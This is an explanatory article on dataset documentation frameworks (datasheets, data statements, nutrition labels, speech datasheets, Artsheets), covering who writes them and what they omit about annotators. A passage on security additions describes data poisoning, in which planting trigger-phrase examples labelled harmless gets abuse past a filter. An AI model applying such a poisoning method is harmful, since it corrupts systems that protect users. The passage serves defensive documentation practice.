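# Datasheets for Datasets and related dataset documentation: what they ask and who fills them in

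## What dataset documentation is for and whom it involves

Dataset documentation describes why a dataset's makers built it, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled the contents, and which uses suit it. In machine learning, it is usually a structured document with set questions or headings. Such a document is a transparency artifact, which an organisation may publish or keep internal. The best-known kind is the datasheet, a list of questions with written answers. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled it on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The paper's first draft circulated in March 2018, when the field had no standard way of documenting a dataset, and two other groups made their own proposals that year.

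### A dataset of 200 tweets

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. One of the earliest, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes. Whenever it put an image in the wrong class, it adjusted the weight it gave to each pixel (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021). This works only if someone has already labeled every image with the correct class.

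*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), a study of different ways to have people label text, provides a small example of a dataset. It took 200 Twitter posts from a larger corpus that other researchers had labelled for hateful content. Each post is an item, and the answer a person attaches to it, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", is a label. The study used the posts for an experiment on annotation, but suppose a developer wants to build a filter from them. The developer could train a program on 150 posts and their labels, called the training data, and hold back the other 50 as test data. The program then labels those 50 without seeing the human labels, and its score is the share on which it agrees with them.

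You can tell little from the filter's score about whether the labels are right. If the annotators mistook a dialect phrase for abuse (and people of different backgrounds do label differently), the filter learns the mistake from the training data, and the same mistake in the test data raises its score. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) makes the general point that training data affect how a system works in use, while test data affect what anyone can measure about it.

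### The people along the chain

The chain starts with the data subjects. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, use this term for anyone a dataset represents, either as a user of the language or as someone the text refers to. A tweet's author and a person the tweet insults are both data subjects. Annotators come next, and they label, rate or describe the items. Three groups of 20 people in the United Kingdom annotated the 200 tweets. Bender and Friedman also count people who transcribe speech as annotators. "Data worker" is a wider term for anyone paid to collect, label or check data.

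Data workers often find work through an intermediary, which for the tweets was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The person or organisation commissioning the work, called the requester, writes the instructions and accepts or rejects the results. According to *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), many such platforms pay workers only after the requester approves their results, and a dissatisfied requester may refuse to pay. The share of a worker's results that are approved is also used as a measure of ability, and requesters can restrict a task to people with an approval rate of, say, 95 per cent. Annotators therefore have a reason to follow instructions they think are wrong without objecting.

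Other projects hire workers through an outsourcing company instead of a platform. *NatCS* (2023), a dataset of customer-support conversations, used workers hired this way. For the spoken part, these workers talked to one another and then transcribed their conversations, so they were both data subjects and annotators. The creators report that they have no detailed demographics for speakers or annotators, only that both groups include men and women of various ages.

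The dataset creator decides what the dataset contains and releases it. In academic work, the creator and the requester are often the same team, as with the tweets. A dataset consumer is anyone who trains, tests or studies a system with data that others made, like the developer of the imaginary filter. The last group is the people the filter affects, such as a user who has never heard of the dataset but whose post disappears.

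Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, group these people into producers and consumers of documentation. They warn that the people who benefit most from a document may not be the ones who have to write it. The writer is usually the dataset creator, who is in the middle of the chain and may know little about either end.

### Four purposes, and where they conflict

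Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings, and found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. The purposes below are therefore mostly hopes supported by arguments, some of which are good.

Gebru and colleagues hope the questions will make dataset creators think before they collect any data, so they want creators to read the whole list while they can still change the plan. A team about to label tweets might notice, for example, that none of its annotators speaks the dialect in the sample. The experimental support is modest. In a laboratory study by Boyd, summarised by Winecoff and Bogen, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often saw the same problems once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into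 concrete plans. The study also tested people who read documentation, so it doesn't show whether writing it changes a creator's mind.

Documentation should also help consumers choose datasets. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues surveyed data specialists online. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said they did some analysis of the data before building a model, and 74 per cent said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. The survey was small and skewed towards the American and European private sector, but it makes it plausible that data specialists want a ready summary.

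A third purpose is reproduction. Gebru and colleagues expect a good datasheet to hold enough information for other researchers to reconstruct the dataset if they don't have access to it or its owner has withdrawn it.

Dataset documentation also supports accountability to outsiders, including regulators, consumer advocates and the data subjects themselves. Bender and Friedman argue for this on legal grounds. In the United States, a person whom the government deprives of liberty or property must have the chance to understand and challenge the decision, which is hard when an automated system made or supported it and nobody can say what data the system learned from. An auditor also cannot deduce from the finished system how people labelled the data, as Winecoff and Bogen note, and this is difficult to reconstruct years later.

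A single document may serve all four purposes badly. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they oppose automating the process because it would remove the reflection involved in answering. The resulting datasheets are written in prose, so finding every dataset whose annotators earned more than a certain hourly rate would require reading a great many of them. *TEDI* (2025) addresses this problem with 143 indicators, each a question with a consistent and verifiable answer, and applies them to more than 100 datasets that combine several kinds of data. These answers can be counted and compared, but a creator can truthfully report that pay was disclosed without considering whether it was fair.

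*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) proposes machine-readable metadata, meaning facts in fixed fields that software can search and check, and argues that filling in the fields prompts creators to reflect. The fields may remind creators that a topic exists, but reasons are harder to fit into a field. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners want to automate as much as possible, even though the rationale behind a decision is hard to automate. The parts that people must write by hand are then the most likely to go out of date, and they are often the most important for judging harm.

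Publishing a datasheet creates a different conflict because, as Gebru and colleagues concede, the datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk. A team writing for regulators has reason to leave out its doubts, but recording them only in an internal file doesn't help anyone outside. Requiring documentation could make this worse. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which their professional association requires documentation in a strict standard format, and researchers respond by reusing old datasets whose paperwork they can copy.

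### Data statements and the Dataset Nutrition Label

Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement for language data. They reason that language varies with the people who produce it, so anyone using the data needs to know who those people were. In their invented example, a hospital in the American Midwest builds a warning system for infectious disease from local tweets and shares it with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, where it fails. The component that picks out English text was trained only on edited American and British writing, so it discards most of Abuja's tweets as "not English". A description of that training data would have given the staff in Abuja a chance to spot the mismatch before they relied on the system.

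The long form of the 2018 data statement has headings for why the texts were chosen, the language variety, the speakers, the annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the genre and topic, and the recording quality. It also has room for other remarks and for the data statements of any source datasets. The writer gives the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of both speakers and annotators, as well as the annotators' relevant training. A short form of 60 to 100 words goes into any paper that uses the dataset. Bender and Friedman estimate that the writing takes two to three hours once the information is available.

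Their two worked examples show how uneven that information can be. One concerns labels for about 19,000 tweets, collected for research on hate speech. The statement describes the 16 expert annotators in detail. They were 13 women and 3 men, aged 20 to 40, chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, and most were native speakers of Danish, although the tweets are in English. For the 1,065 crowdworkers, it gives only their country of residence. It also records that about 23 per cent of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, which anyone looking for data on hate speech in general would need to know.

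The other example is a collection of 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. The long statement notes that information about the first transcribers is unavailable because a transcription company produced the first transcripts. The short form describes the transcribers as highly educated and highly fluent in English and French. That fits the researchers and doctoral students who checked the transcripts, but the short form does not mention that information about the first transcribers is missing.

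By its third version, in 2024, the scheme had grown to 17 headings. McMillan-Major and Bender explain each heading separately for creators and for readers, and they word the questions to suit both a dataset still being planned and a finished one. This is a sensible attempt to serve both uses with one form, though it makes the form longer.

Holland and colleagues aimed for brevity instead. Their Dataset Nutrition Label looks like the panel on packaged food and gives a data specialist a quick overview before anyone builds a model. The prototype has seven modules. Only the one for basic metadata, such as file format, size, licence and share of missing cells, is compulsory. The others cover the data's origin, descriptions of the variables, simple statistics, plots of pairs of variables, synthetic data from a statistical model, and correlations with an outside reference such as the census. Software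 can produce some of these with little human effort. The team tried the label on a table of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals, and the census module showed a slight positive correlation between payments and the share of a postal area's population that is white.

Holland and colleagues say anyone can make a Label, though they suggest that it may need to disclose who made it and how that person is connected to the dataset. None of the seven modules has a place for annotators. This omission matters for a set of labelled tweets, though hardly for a table of company payments.

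Users soon objected that a single static label could not suit everybody. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) presents a version in which the reader picks an intended use and sees alerts relevant to it. For background description, the team took many questions from datasheets, which are longer than the label.

### Three kinds of record concerning annotators

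Documentation about annotators consists of facts that the requester or dataset creator reports. The data statement in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, for example, gives the platform, the three groups of 20 annotators, the country, a minimum age of 18 and pay of at least £16 an hour. The researchers also note that they recorded no further demographics. They added recruitment and pay, which are not on Bender and Friedman's original list.

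Disaggregated labels, which record each annotator's answer separately, are part of the data and can exist without any description. Requesters commonly give one task to several workers and combine the answers, as Kashima and colleagues explain. If three of five annotators call a tweet hateful and two do not, a majority vote leaves the single label "hateful". A dataset with disaggregated labels keeps all five answers, so a consumer can see that the annotators disagreed, but not why. To protect annotators' privacy, McMillan-Major and Bender advise creators to report demographics for the dataset as a whole. If a creator follows that advice, consumers cannot tell whether the two dissenters had anything in common.

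Documentation by annotators is their own account of the task, its instructions and conditions, and the cases they disputed. Suppose one of the five annotators had written, "The instructions had no option for a tweet that quotes a slur to condemn it, so I marked those hateful to be safe." That note would change how a consumer reads the label, and the consumer couldn't learn this from a table of ages and pay rates or from the five separate answers. Bender and Friedman's hate-speech statement contains no such passage. Zeerak Waseem, who had collected the tweets, provided the information and approved the text, while the crowdworkers and experts are only described by others.

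McMillan-Major and Bender recommend seeking input from as many of the people involved in making a dataset as possible, which would include annotators. They use "we recommend" to mark one good way to proceed, which is weaker than "should" and weaker still than an instruction. In 2022 work cited in *Under the Surface* (2024), Milagros Miceli and colleagues went further, arguing for designing documentation around the needs of data workers and for recording how people produce data as well as what the finished dataset contains.

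## Datasheets for Datasets: the questions and the expected author

### The comparison with electronic components

Gebru and colleagues compare datasets to electronic components, which all come with a datasheet, however simple the part. A resistor's datasheet lists its resistance, tolerance and operating temperatures, and the tests behind those figures. Much of the comparison holds. An engineer building a radio and a developer building a tweet filter both depend on components or data that strangers made, and must judge beforehand whether they suit the job. In both cases the supplier writes the datasheet because the supplier has the information.

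The comparison with electronic components is weaker when it comes to how suppliers know their answers are correct. The ohm is an international unit, and manufacturers measure resistance by standard methods. If a sheet gives 100 ohms with a tolerance of 1 per cent, a buyer can measure the part and expect a reading between 99 and 101. There is no unit for how well 200 tweets represent Twitter, and no standard test of whether annotators understood their instructions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) also criticises datasheets for having no scoring rubric, which leaves reviewers without a consistent way to evaluate datasets. That criticism is fair, but reviewers using a rubric would grade only what creators had written, so they could give a false answer the same score as a true one.

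Readers can check some of a datasheet's answers against the dataset's files, such as the number of tweets or whether there are duplicates. For others, such as what the requester paid the annotators or whether an ethics board reviewed the study, they have only the writer's word. A datasheet is therefore not proof of what a dataset contains or how it was made. In the blank template that Microsoft distributes, Gebru and colleagues tell creators to be "as transparent and forthcoming as possible", but they propose no inspection to verify the answers.

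### Fifty-seven questions in seven groups

The wording changed between versions. The final text, in the December 2021 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, has 57 numbered questions. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on extracting dataset metadata automatically, gives the same number. Seven of the questions are "Any other comments?", one at the end of each group, leaving 50 substantive questions. Microsoft's template has 59 because it includes two separate questions on whether the dataset relates to people. The 2021 text replaced each with an instruction to skip ahead if it doesn't.

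| Group | Questions, leaving out "Any other comments?" | When creators answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No time given |
| Composition | 15 | After collecting the data |
| Collection process | 11 | After collecting the data |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | After finishing this work |
| Uses | 5 | No time given |
| Distribution | 6 | Before distributing the dataset |
| Maintenance | 7 | Before distributing the dataset |

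Dataset creators are supposed to read the questions well before they answer them. In the 2021 text, they read the composition and collection questions before gathering any data, and the labelling questions before labelling starts. The template is stricter and tells them to read all seven groups of questions before collection. A team that reads the question about pay while drawing up its budget can still raise the rate, but by the day of release it can only report what it paid.

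Creators can skip questions that don't apply, including nine that concern only datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues want "relate to people" read broadly, so that it includes any text that people wrote. They also accept that creators may not know every answer, and prefer a partial datasheet to none.

**Motivation.** Creators state why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it, with the name and number of any grant. The stated purpose should be specific enough to be useful. For the 200 tweets from the previous section, the researchers would write that they wanted to compare ways of having people label text. Someone developing a filter would then know that nobody picked the posts for that use. A resistor's datasheet needs no such entry, because the part works the same way whatever its maker's reasons were.

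**Composition.** This is the longest group of questions, and its answers are the easiest to check against the files. Creators describe the items and labels, count them, and report known errors and missing information. If the dataset is a sample, they name the larger set and explain how they tested whether the sample represents it, or why it doesn't. They also say whether the dataset depends on anything outside itself. For example, researchers often release tweets as a list of identification numbers for the consumer to look up, and a post can no longer be retrieved once its author deletes it. An adequate answer would therefore say whether an archived copy exists and what restrictions or fees apply.

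Three composition questions apply to datasets about people. They cover which subpopulations the dataset identifies, whether someone could identify individuals, either directly or by combining the dataset with other data, and whether it contains sensitive details such as health, religion or union membership. For a dataset of tweets, "We removed the usernames" is a poor answer to the second question, because anyone can search for the text of a post online and perhaps find its author.

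**Collection process.** Creators explain how they obtained each piece of data, including whether they observed it, got it from the people concerned or inferred it from something else. A column of ages looks the same whether people gave their ages or a program guessed them from their writing, so creators should say which, and how anyone checked the guesses. They also say when they collected the data and when the material was created, because a recent crawl may include old news articles. On consent, Gebru and colleagues ask for the exact language people agreed to, with a link or a copy, and a description of any way to withdraw. This is much better than just "participants consented", and creators could sensibly be as specific in other answers.

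The section on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling has three questions: what creators did to the data, whether they kept the raw version, and whether others can get the software they used. The answers are meant to show consumers which tasks the processing has ruled out. For example, if a creator has reduced each review to a "bag of words", which records word counts but not word order, nobody can use the data to study word order.

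**Uses.** Creators list earlier uses and possible new ones, and name tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. The hardest question in the datasheet is probably whether anything in the composition, collection or labelling could lead to unfair treatment or other harm later, and what a consumer could do about it, because the writer has to predict harm from facts about how the dataset was made. For the tweets, a good answer might be that annotators who didn't know a dialect may have marked its ordinary words as abuse, and that a developer should have speakers of the dialect review a sample before using the labels.

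The distribution questions are mostly about licences, fees, export controls and means of access. Under maintenance, creators name whoever hosts the dataset, give a contact, and say whether there is a list of known errors. They also describe their plans for old versions, any limit on how long they may keep people's data, and how outsiders can contribute. If they plan to update the dataset, they are asked to say how often, who will do it, and how consumers will hear about it. A promise to update "as needed" gives consumers little of this information.

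### How the questions took shape

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over roughly two years. They began with a list drawn from their own experience and tried it on two well-known datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild (a collection of news photographs) and a set of film reviews compiled by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University. While writing these two datasheets, they found gaps, repetitions and unclear wording in the questions. They had chosen the datasets largely because the creators had documented them unusually well, which made the test easier.

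Next they gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, and sometimes helped the teams write their datasheets. They looked for questions that didn't get the information they wanted. Meanwhile, dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the public draft of March 2018. The paper has no numbers from the company trials, such as how many teams took part or how long a datasheet took them, so readers can't check the lessons drawn from those trials.

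The teams were less likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, as they were in the early list's "Legal and Ethical Considerations" section. Gebru and colleagues deleted that section and moved its subjects into the stages where they come up, so that consent, for instance, is now covered under collection. They also added the section on uses. Seven years after the first draft, *Datasheets Aren't Enough* still lists legal and ethical considerations as one of the seven groups and omits uses.

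Another change was meant to discourage yes/no answers, but it succeeded only in part. About two thirds of the 50 questions still begin by asking for a yes or no, as in "Is there an erratum?", and usually then ask for a description. A hurried creator can skip the description and still give an answer that is often accurate.

A team of lawyers also reviewed the list. In response to their feedback, Gebru and colleagues replaced questions that explicitly asked about regulatory compliance with factual ones. Some of the composition questions, for example, cover facts relevant to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A creator reports that the data reveal people's health or religion but doesn't have to say whether collecting the data was legal. This is sensible, because few dataset creators are competent to give a legal opinion, but it leaves the conclusion to readers, many of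 whom are no better qualified. Publishing a datasheet also still carries legal risk, since a plain statement that nobody obtained consent may be more useful to an opposing lawyer than a vague claim of compliance.

### The film reviews and the faces

The published example is the datasheet for Pang and Lee's "polarity" dataset, first released in 2002 for research on distinguishing favourable from unfavourable text. Each item is a film review from an internet newsgroup with a positive or negative label. In one negative review, the writer complains about the ending of John Sayles's *Limbo*. The original release had 1,400 reviews and version 2.0 has 2,000.

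Much of the datasheet is informative. The reviews are a sample with at most 40 by any one author, and no one tested whether they represent the larger set. Nobody had to read the reviews to label them, because a program searched each text for a star rating, turned the rating into a label and then deleted it from the text. An earlier version of the datasheet gives the conversion rule:

- Out of five stars, four or more counts as positive and two or fewer as negative.
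- Out of four stars, three or more counts as positive and one or fewer as negative.
- Pang and Lee discarded everything in between.

Details like this justify writing a datasheet, because a consumer can infer that a program trained on these reviews had no lukewarm examples and may do badly on ordinary opinions, many of which are lukewarm. According to the same version, the software also sometimes missed half stars, which affected the negative labels. For example, a rating of two and a half stars out of five, read as two, would become a negative review.

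Several other answers are marked as unknown to the datasheet's authors. Gebru and colleagues didn't know who collected the data, how the collectors were paid, what tools and procedures they used, or over what period. They also didn't know whether the data might count as confidential or whether there had been an ethical review. They hadn't made the dataset and couldn't find the answers in the available documents, a common difficulty with retrospective datasheets. Earlier versions had only "Unknown", and the longer wording is better because it leaves open that Pang and Lee knew. One earlier version also lists the dataset owner's contact details as unknown, although its instructions a few lines later are to contact the original authors with corrections.

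The datasheet also dates version 2.0 to 2014, which is probably a mistake for 2004, the year of the accompanying Pang and Lee paper. The error is harmless, but people who care about documentation more than most missed it during two years of revision.

Earlier drafts included a second example datasheet, for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs from news sites that researchers mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. Researchers use it to test whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person. The text of the datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749, but a table in it gives 5,649. The text must be right, since 1,680 people appear more than once and 4,069 appear once, for a total of 5,749.

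The datasheet's best contribution is a demographic breakdown that was missing from the original release. Men make up 77.5 per cent of the people shown, 83.5 per cent are White, and only 1.57 per cent are aged 20 or under. Other researchers measured these proportions later, so a consumer in 2007 would have had to measure them independently or go without. The answer on harm, that the risk is minimal because the photographs were already public, is much weaker. Appearing in a newspaper is not the same as appearing in a test set for face recognition. The next answer also advises against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, a warning that would be unnecessary if the risk were minimal.

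### What creators must say about crowdworkers

One of the 57 questions mentions crowdworkers. It is question 24, in the collection group, and it asks who was involved in collecting the data (for example, students, crowdworkers or contractors) and how they were compensated (for example, how much crowdworkers were paid). An adequate answer for the 200 tweets would name the platform, describe the three groups of annotators and give their hourly pay.

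It is good that the questions cover pay, which the original data statement doesn't. But the question about people and their pay is under collection, and labelling has its own group of questions. A creator who downloaded the tweets without help and then hired 60 people to label them could answer, with some justification, that one researcher collected the data and drew a normal salary. The three labelling questions wouldn't correct this, because they are about procedures, raw data and software. None of them mentions the annotators' instructions, how often annotators disagreed, or what happened to minority answers. A conscientious creator could treat each annotator's answers as "raw" data and keep them, but the wording doesn't suggest this.

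The questions on notice and consent are about the people whose data the creator collected. Datasheets for Datasets does not require creators to report whether annotators knew what their labels were for, or whether they could refuse a distressing item without losing pay. The composition questions cover offensive or upsetting content, which helps consumers who are about to open the files but comes too late for annotators who have already read every post.

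The two worked examples show little about how to document crowdwork. No annotators labelled the film reviews, the only example kept in the published paper, so it has no crowdwork to document. For the faces, three workers on Mechanical Turk judged the age, gender and race of the person in each photograph, for the later study that produced the percentages. The datasheet's answer to the question on people and pay mentions that these workers came from Mechanical Turk but gives no rate of pay. It also leaves out the unidentified "operator" who did the labelling that defines the dataset. According to other answers, the operator threw out false detections and matched faces to names using the captions.

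The dataset's creator is expected to answer these questions. Gebru and colleagues address the instructions to creators, but note that the writer may sometimes be someone else, as they were themselves. They point to a datasheet by Yang Trista Cao and Hal Daumé, a co-author of the datasheets paper, as an example written by a dataset's own creators. They don't ask annotators to write or check any part of the datasheet. The last question under maintenance is about other people's contributions to the dataset, not to the datasheet. An annotator who remembers the instructions differently from the requester has nowhere to record that, except perhaps under "Any other comments?", which the creator fills in.

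### Why a person should write it

The argument against automation is that it would spare creators the thinking the questions are meant to provoke. This argument is stronger for some questions than for others. A program can't decide whether a set of film reviews is safe to use for judging job applicants, and a creator who never faces the question may not notice the danger. But software would have counted the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild correctly, and automating that count would not have reduced anyone's moral reflection.

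The argument also assumes that the writer can still change the dataset, or at least the next one. Gebru and colleagues wrote their datasheet for Pang and Lee's film reviews long after the dataset's release, too late to affect how it was collected. The datasheet could still help readers, and a correct answer from software helps them as much as a correct answer from a person. But a person has to know enough to notice when the software is wrong.

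### Limits the authors acknowledge

Datasheets take time, and Gebru and colleagues don't estimate how much. They expect creators to save some time by handling fewer one-off queries from users, but they say that organisations will have to change their workflows and incentives. This may be the most serious limit, since the creator does the work and much of the benefit goes to strangers. A datasheet does let creators show that they take transparency seriously, which may be enough incentive for a university group that wants other people to use its dataset. It is less attractive to a company team that will never share its data outside the company, and Gebru and colleagues accept that some questions, written with public research datasets in mind, matter less to such teams.

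Datasets that change are also difficult to document. If a dataset changes only occasionally, its creators can issue a new datasheet with each version. There is no comparable advice for a dataset that grows every day, such as a feed of user posts. Some answers in its datasheet could stay the same for years, while others, such as the number of items, would be out of date within a day.

Creators also can't foresee every use, so a list of unsuitable tasks is always incomplete, and a task missing from it may still be unsuitable. Even a known risk can be hard to measure. Checking whether a face dataset underrepresents a group requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and creators may lack that information because they respected people's privacy. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, crowdworkers judged each person's group from the pictures, so the percentages record how strangers perceived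 people rather than how those people would describe themselves.

For data about people, Gebru and colleagues suggest working with specialists in fields such as anthropology and sociology, because what counts as respectful collection depends on history and place. They conclude that the benefits of datasheets outweigh the drawbacks. They may well be right, but this is a judgement, as the paper doesn't measure the benefits or the drawbacks.

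### Added questions for speech and security

Gebru and colleagues invite dataset creators to add questions to the general list or cut them from it. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds 28 questions for speech recordings, to be used alongside the original ones. The team, mostly from Sony AI, reviewed 178 studies and 220 speech datasets to find out what creators had not documented. Fewer than 10 per cent of the datasets were balanced by gender and age. The team doesn't want to make balance compulsory, because that would penalise people who record little-studied languages, whose speakers may be hard to find at all.

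Many of the additions adapt a general question so that a speech researcher can answer it properly. For "How many instances?", creators report the hours of speech, number of speakers and number of words, if possible for each group of speakers. They say whether people read from a script or talked freely, since people articulate more carefully when they read aloud. They also report whether anyone removed background noise, because poorer neighbourhoods tend to be noisier and careless cleaning may remove their residents from the data. Creators also specify whether they cut personal details from the transcript, the audio or both. The review found that they often remove a name from the transcript but leave it audible in the recording.

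The questions on transcription improve on the original questions about annotators. Creators report how much training the transcribers had and how well they knew the subject matter, vocabulary and dialects on the recordings. They also report how consistent the transcribers were and how their work was checked. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues justify these questions by citing Wirth and colleagues, who traced more than 15 per cent of a speech recogniser's apparent errors to flawed reference transcripts. Transcripts of African American English, for example, often contain errors when the transcribers don't speak it. A consumer who knows that the transcribers didn't speak the dialect can have a few recordings transcribed again before attributing errors to the recogniser.

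Creators should also publish their conventions for swear words, unfinished sentences and unusual pronunciations. Two Korean government speech collections give both the standard spelling and the actual pronunciation when a speaker departs from the norm, but in opposite orders. Anyone who merges the two collections without knowing this will mix up the spellings and pronunciations.

All of this documentation is still about annotators rather than by them. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues are less strict than the original paper about who answers the questions, and think that dataset users can learn from working through them too. They recommend involving users, data subjects and affected communities, but do not mention transcribers. The closest they come to including them is in a question about further documents, where they suggest that a project's files should include the agreements it signed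 with annotators.

The security additions are shorter. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that existing datasheets had no questions aimed specifically at attacks, and proposed four:

- Under motivation, does the dataset's purpose make it a likelier target, as it might in finance or law enforcement?
- Under preprocessing, what did the creators do to protect it, such as searching the training data for harmful items?
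- Under uses, is there a list of known successful attacks and malicious access?
- Under maintenance, will there be security updates?

One threat behind these questions is poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. For the tweet filter, an attacker might add hundreds of abusive posts labelled harmless, all containing the same odd phrase, and later use that phrase to get abuse past the filter. The general datasheet has a question about errors, but a creator could answer it honestly without considering that someone might have introduced them deliberately.

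Full answers to the new questions are riskier than full answers to the original ones, because a creator who writes that nobody has screened the data helps the consumer but also tells an attacker where to start. Appel acknowledges this, and adds that the person writing the datasheet may not have the information and may fill the gap with something false. That worry is realistic. In an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, which Appel cites, almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. Appel suggests testing whether the new questions make any difference by having an organisation require them for only some of its systems, then having researchers attack all of its systems in the same way.

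## Artsheets: documentation for art and music datasets

The general datasheet includes a question about how well a sample represents the larger set. This is hard to answer for paintings, because several people have usually made selections before the dataset creator does. *Artsheets for Art Datasets* (Srinivasan, Denton and colleagues, 2021) revises the datasheet with this in mind. The new version, the Artsheet, covers visual art and music. The team had backgrounds ranging from art history to computer vision and spent three months on the project.

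### Why an art dataset is never a random sample

Paintings sampled at random from a website would not be a random sample of art. If volunteers upload the images, they can only upload works that someone has already photographed, and small museums often can't afford to photograph much. Long before that, curators and collectors decided what to buy, and many works rotted or were thrown away. Srinivasan and colleagues add that collecting has often gone together with empire, so a museum may own an object because a colonial power took it.

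*Artsheets for Art Datasets* cites *Diversity of Artists in Major U.S. Museums* (2018), a study of 18 large American museums in which 85 per cent of the artists were white and 87 per cent were men. The study reports that only one of the museums published any information on gender, for some of its artists, and none published ethnicity, so the researchers had crowdworkers look up each artist and say how confident they were in their answers. Anyone who builds a dataset from such catalogues and wants to report the artists' gender and ethnicity will need similar guesswork.

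A museum's cataloguing habits affect a dataset too. *ArtiFact* (2026) describes a dataset of museum records, of which 53 per cent come from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, 38 per cent from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 9 per cent from the Art Institute of Chicago. Most objects with a known location have a link to Europe. But the Rijksmuseum almost never fills in the "culture" field, and only about 17 per cent of all records have an entry there, mostly from the Metropolitan. Japanese, Greek and American are among the most frequent entries. A developer who judged coverage by counting these entries would badly underestimate how European the dataset is.

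### What the Artsheet adds

The Artsheet has 44 questions, and Srinivasan and colleagues mark the 17 that they adapted from the general datasheet.

| Group | Adapted | New |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1 | 2 |
| Provenance | 0 | 6 |
| Composition | 5 | 3 |
| Collection | 2 | 4 |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | 4 |
| Uses and distribution | 4 | 1 |
| Data generation | 0 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 2 |

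The count of new questions is slightly too high, because both of the "new" maintenance questions, on updates and on contributions from outsiders, have close counterparts in the original datasheet. The Artsheet also omits the original's question about crowdworkers' pay and "Any other comments?". Creators could fill in the original datasheet as well, but the team's two examples answer only the Artsheet questions.

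**Provenance.** The provenance of a work is the record of where it has been and who has owned it. Dataset creators report whether the collection has a policy on how works changed hands, whether the dataset includes ownership histories and legal documents, and who verified the works' authenticity. Attribution can go beyond a single artist to the patron who commissioned a painting, the workshop assistants, or the people who remixed a song. Other questions cover reviews and interpretations, and how works affiliated with Indigenous and minority groups gained approval for use in the dataset.

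Srinivasan and colleagues justify the questions about provenance with the example of a seventeenth-century painting by Carel Fabritius, whose recorded history includes a misidentification, a misattribution and lost documents. A program that learns from the wrong label will repeat it. But each work has its own provenance, and the Artsheet has only one answer for the whole dataset, so 80,000 ownership histories would have to fit into a paragraph. It would be more useful to ask what share of the works have a documented history and which field contains it.

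The five questions on data generation, all new, are for datasets that contain machine-made work or that people may use to produce it. Creators name the source works and any licences those works require. They also report what permissions a consumer needs before generating new material from the dataset, how much the computing cost, and which biases the generated items may have.

The other additions are spread over the remaining groups:

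- If someone translated a description, such as that of an Aboriginal artwork, creators explain how they checked the translation (new).
- For photographs of objects, they describe the camera and lighting and what these may have hidden (adapted), and say which side of the object the picture shows (new). This matters more for a sculpture than for a drawing.
- They say whether they have permission to collect and reproduce culturally sensitive material, including secret or sacred objects that outsiders may not be allowed to see (new).
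- They describe the annotators' education, location and social background, and whether they were qualified for the task (new).
- They describe any guidelines for labelling (new).

The last two fill a real gap in the general datasheet's labelling questions, though it is still the creator who answers them.

Two of the collection questions can conflict. One asks creators to show that the works come from a wide range of communities, and the other asks about permission for sacred objects. Adding photographs from an ethnographic museum could improve the answer to the first but worsen the answer to the second. It is right to leave out an object that a community doesn't want seen, but on the Artsheet this omission looks the same as neglect.

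### ArtEmis: emotions about 80,031 artworks

To try out the questions, Srinivasan and colleagues wrote two retrospective Artsheets. One is for *ArtEmis* (Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of emotional reactions to 80,031 artworks by 1,119 artists. The artworks came from WikiArt, an online collection that anyone can edit. At least five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one, picked their main emotion from a list of eight (or "something else") and explained the choice in writing. One worker thought a woman in a painting looked sad, "like a bird who lives in a golden cage".

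The Artsheet's main finding on coverage is that ArtEmis inherits the make-up of WikiArt as it stood in 2015, because its creators used no other source. The works are mostly European and North American and date from the last six centuries, though the Artsheet also lists Japanese ukiyo-e prints among the styles. Srinivasan and colleagues could not find out why WikiArt has this make-up, since there is little public information on how it grew. They guess that Achlioptas and colleagues chose it for its size.

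The works have little documented provenance, and nobody involved vouches for them. For some works, WikiArt gives a location and the copyright status, and the only person it credits is the artist. Its terms make whoever uploads a picture responsible for the content. The ArtEmis terms of use make researchers responsible for any claims arising from their use of the dataset, including their use of copyrighted pictures.

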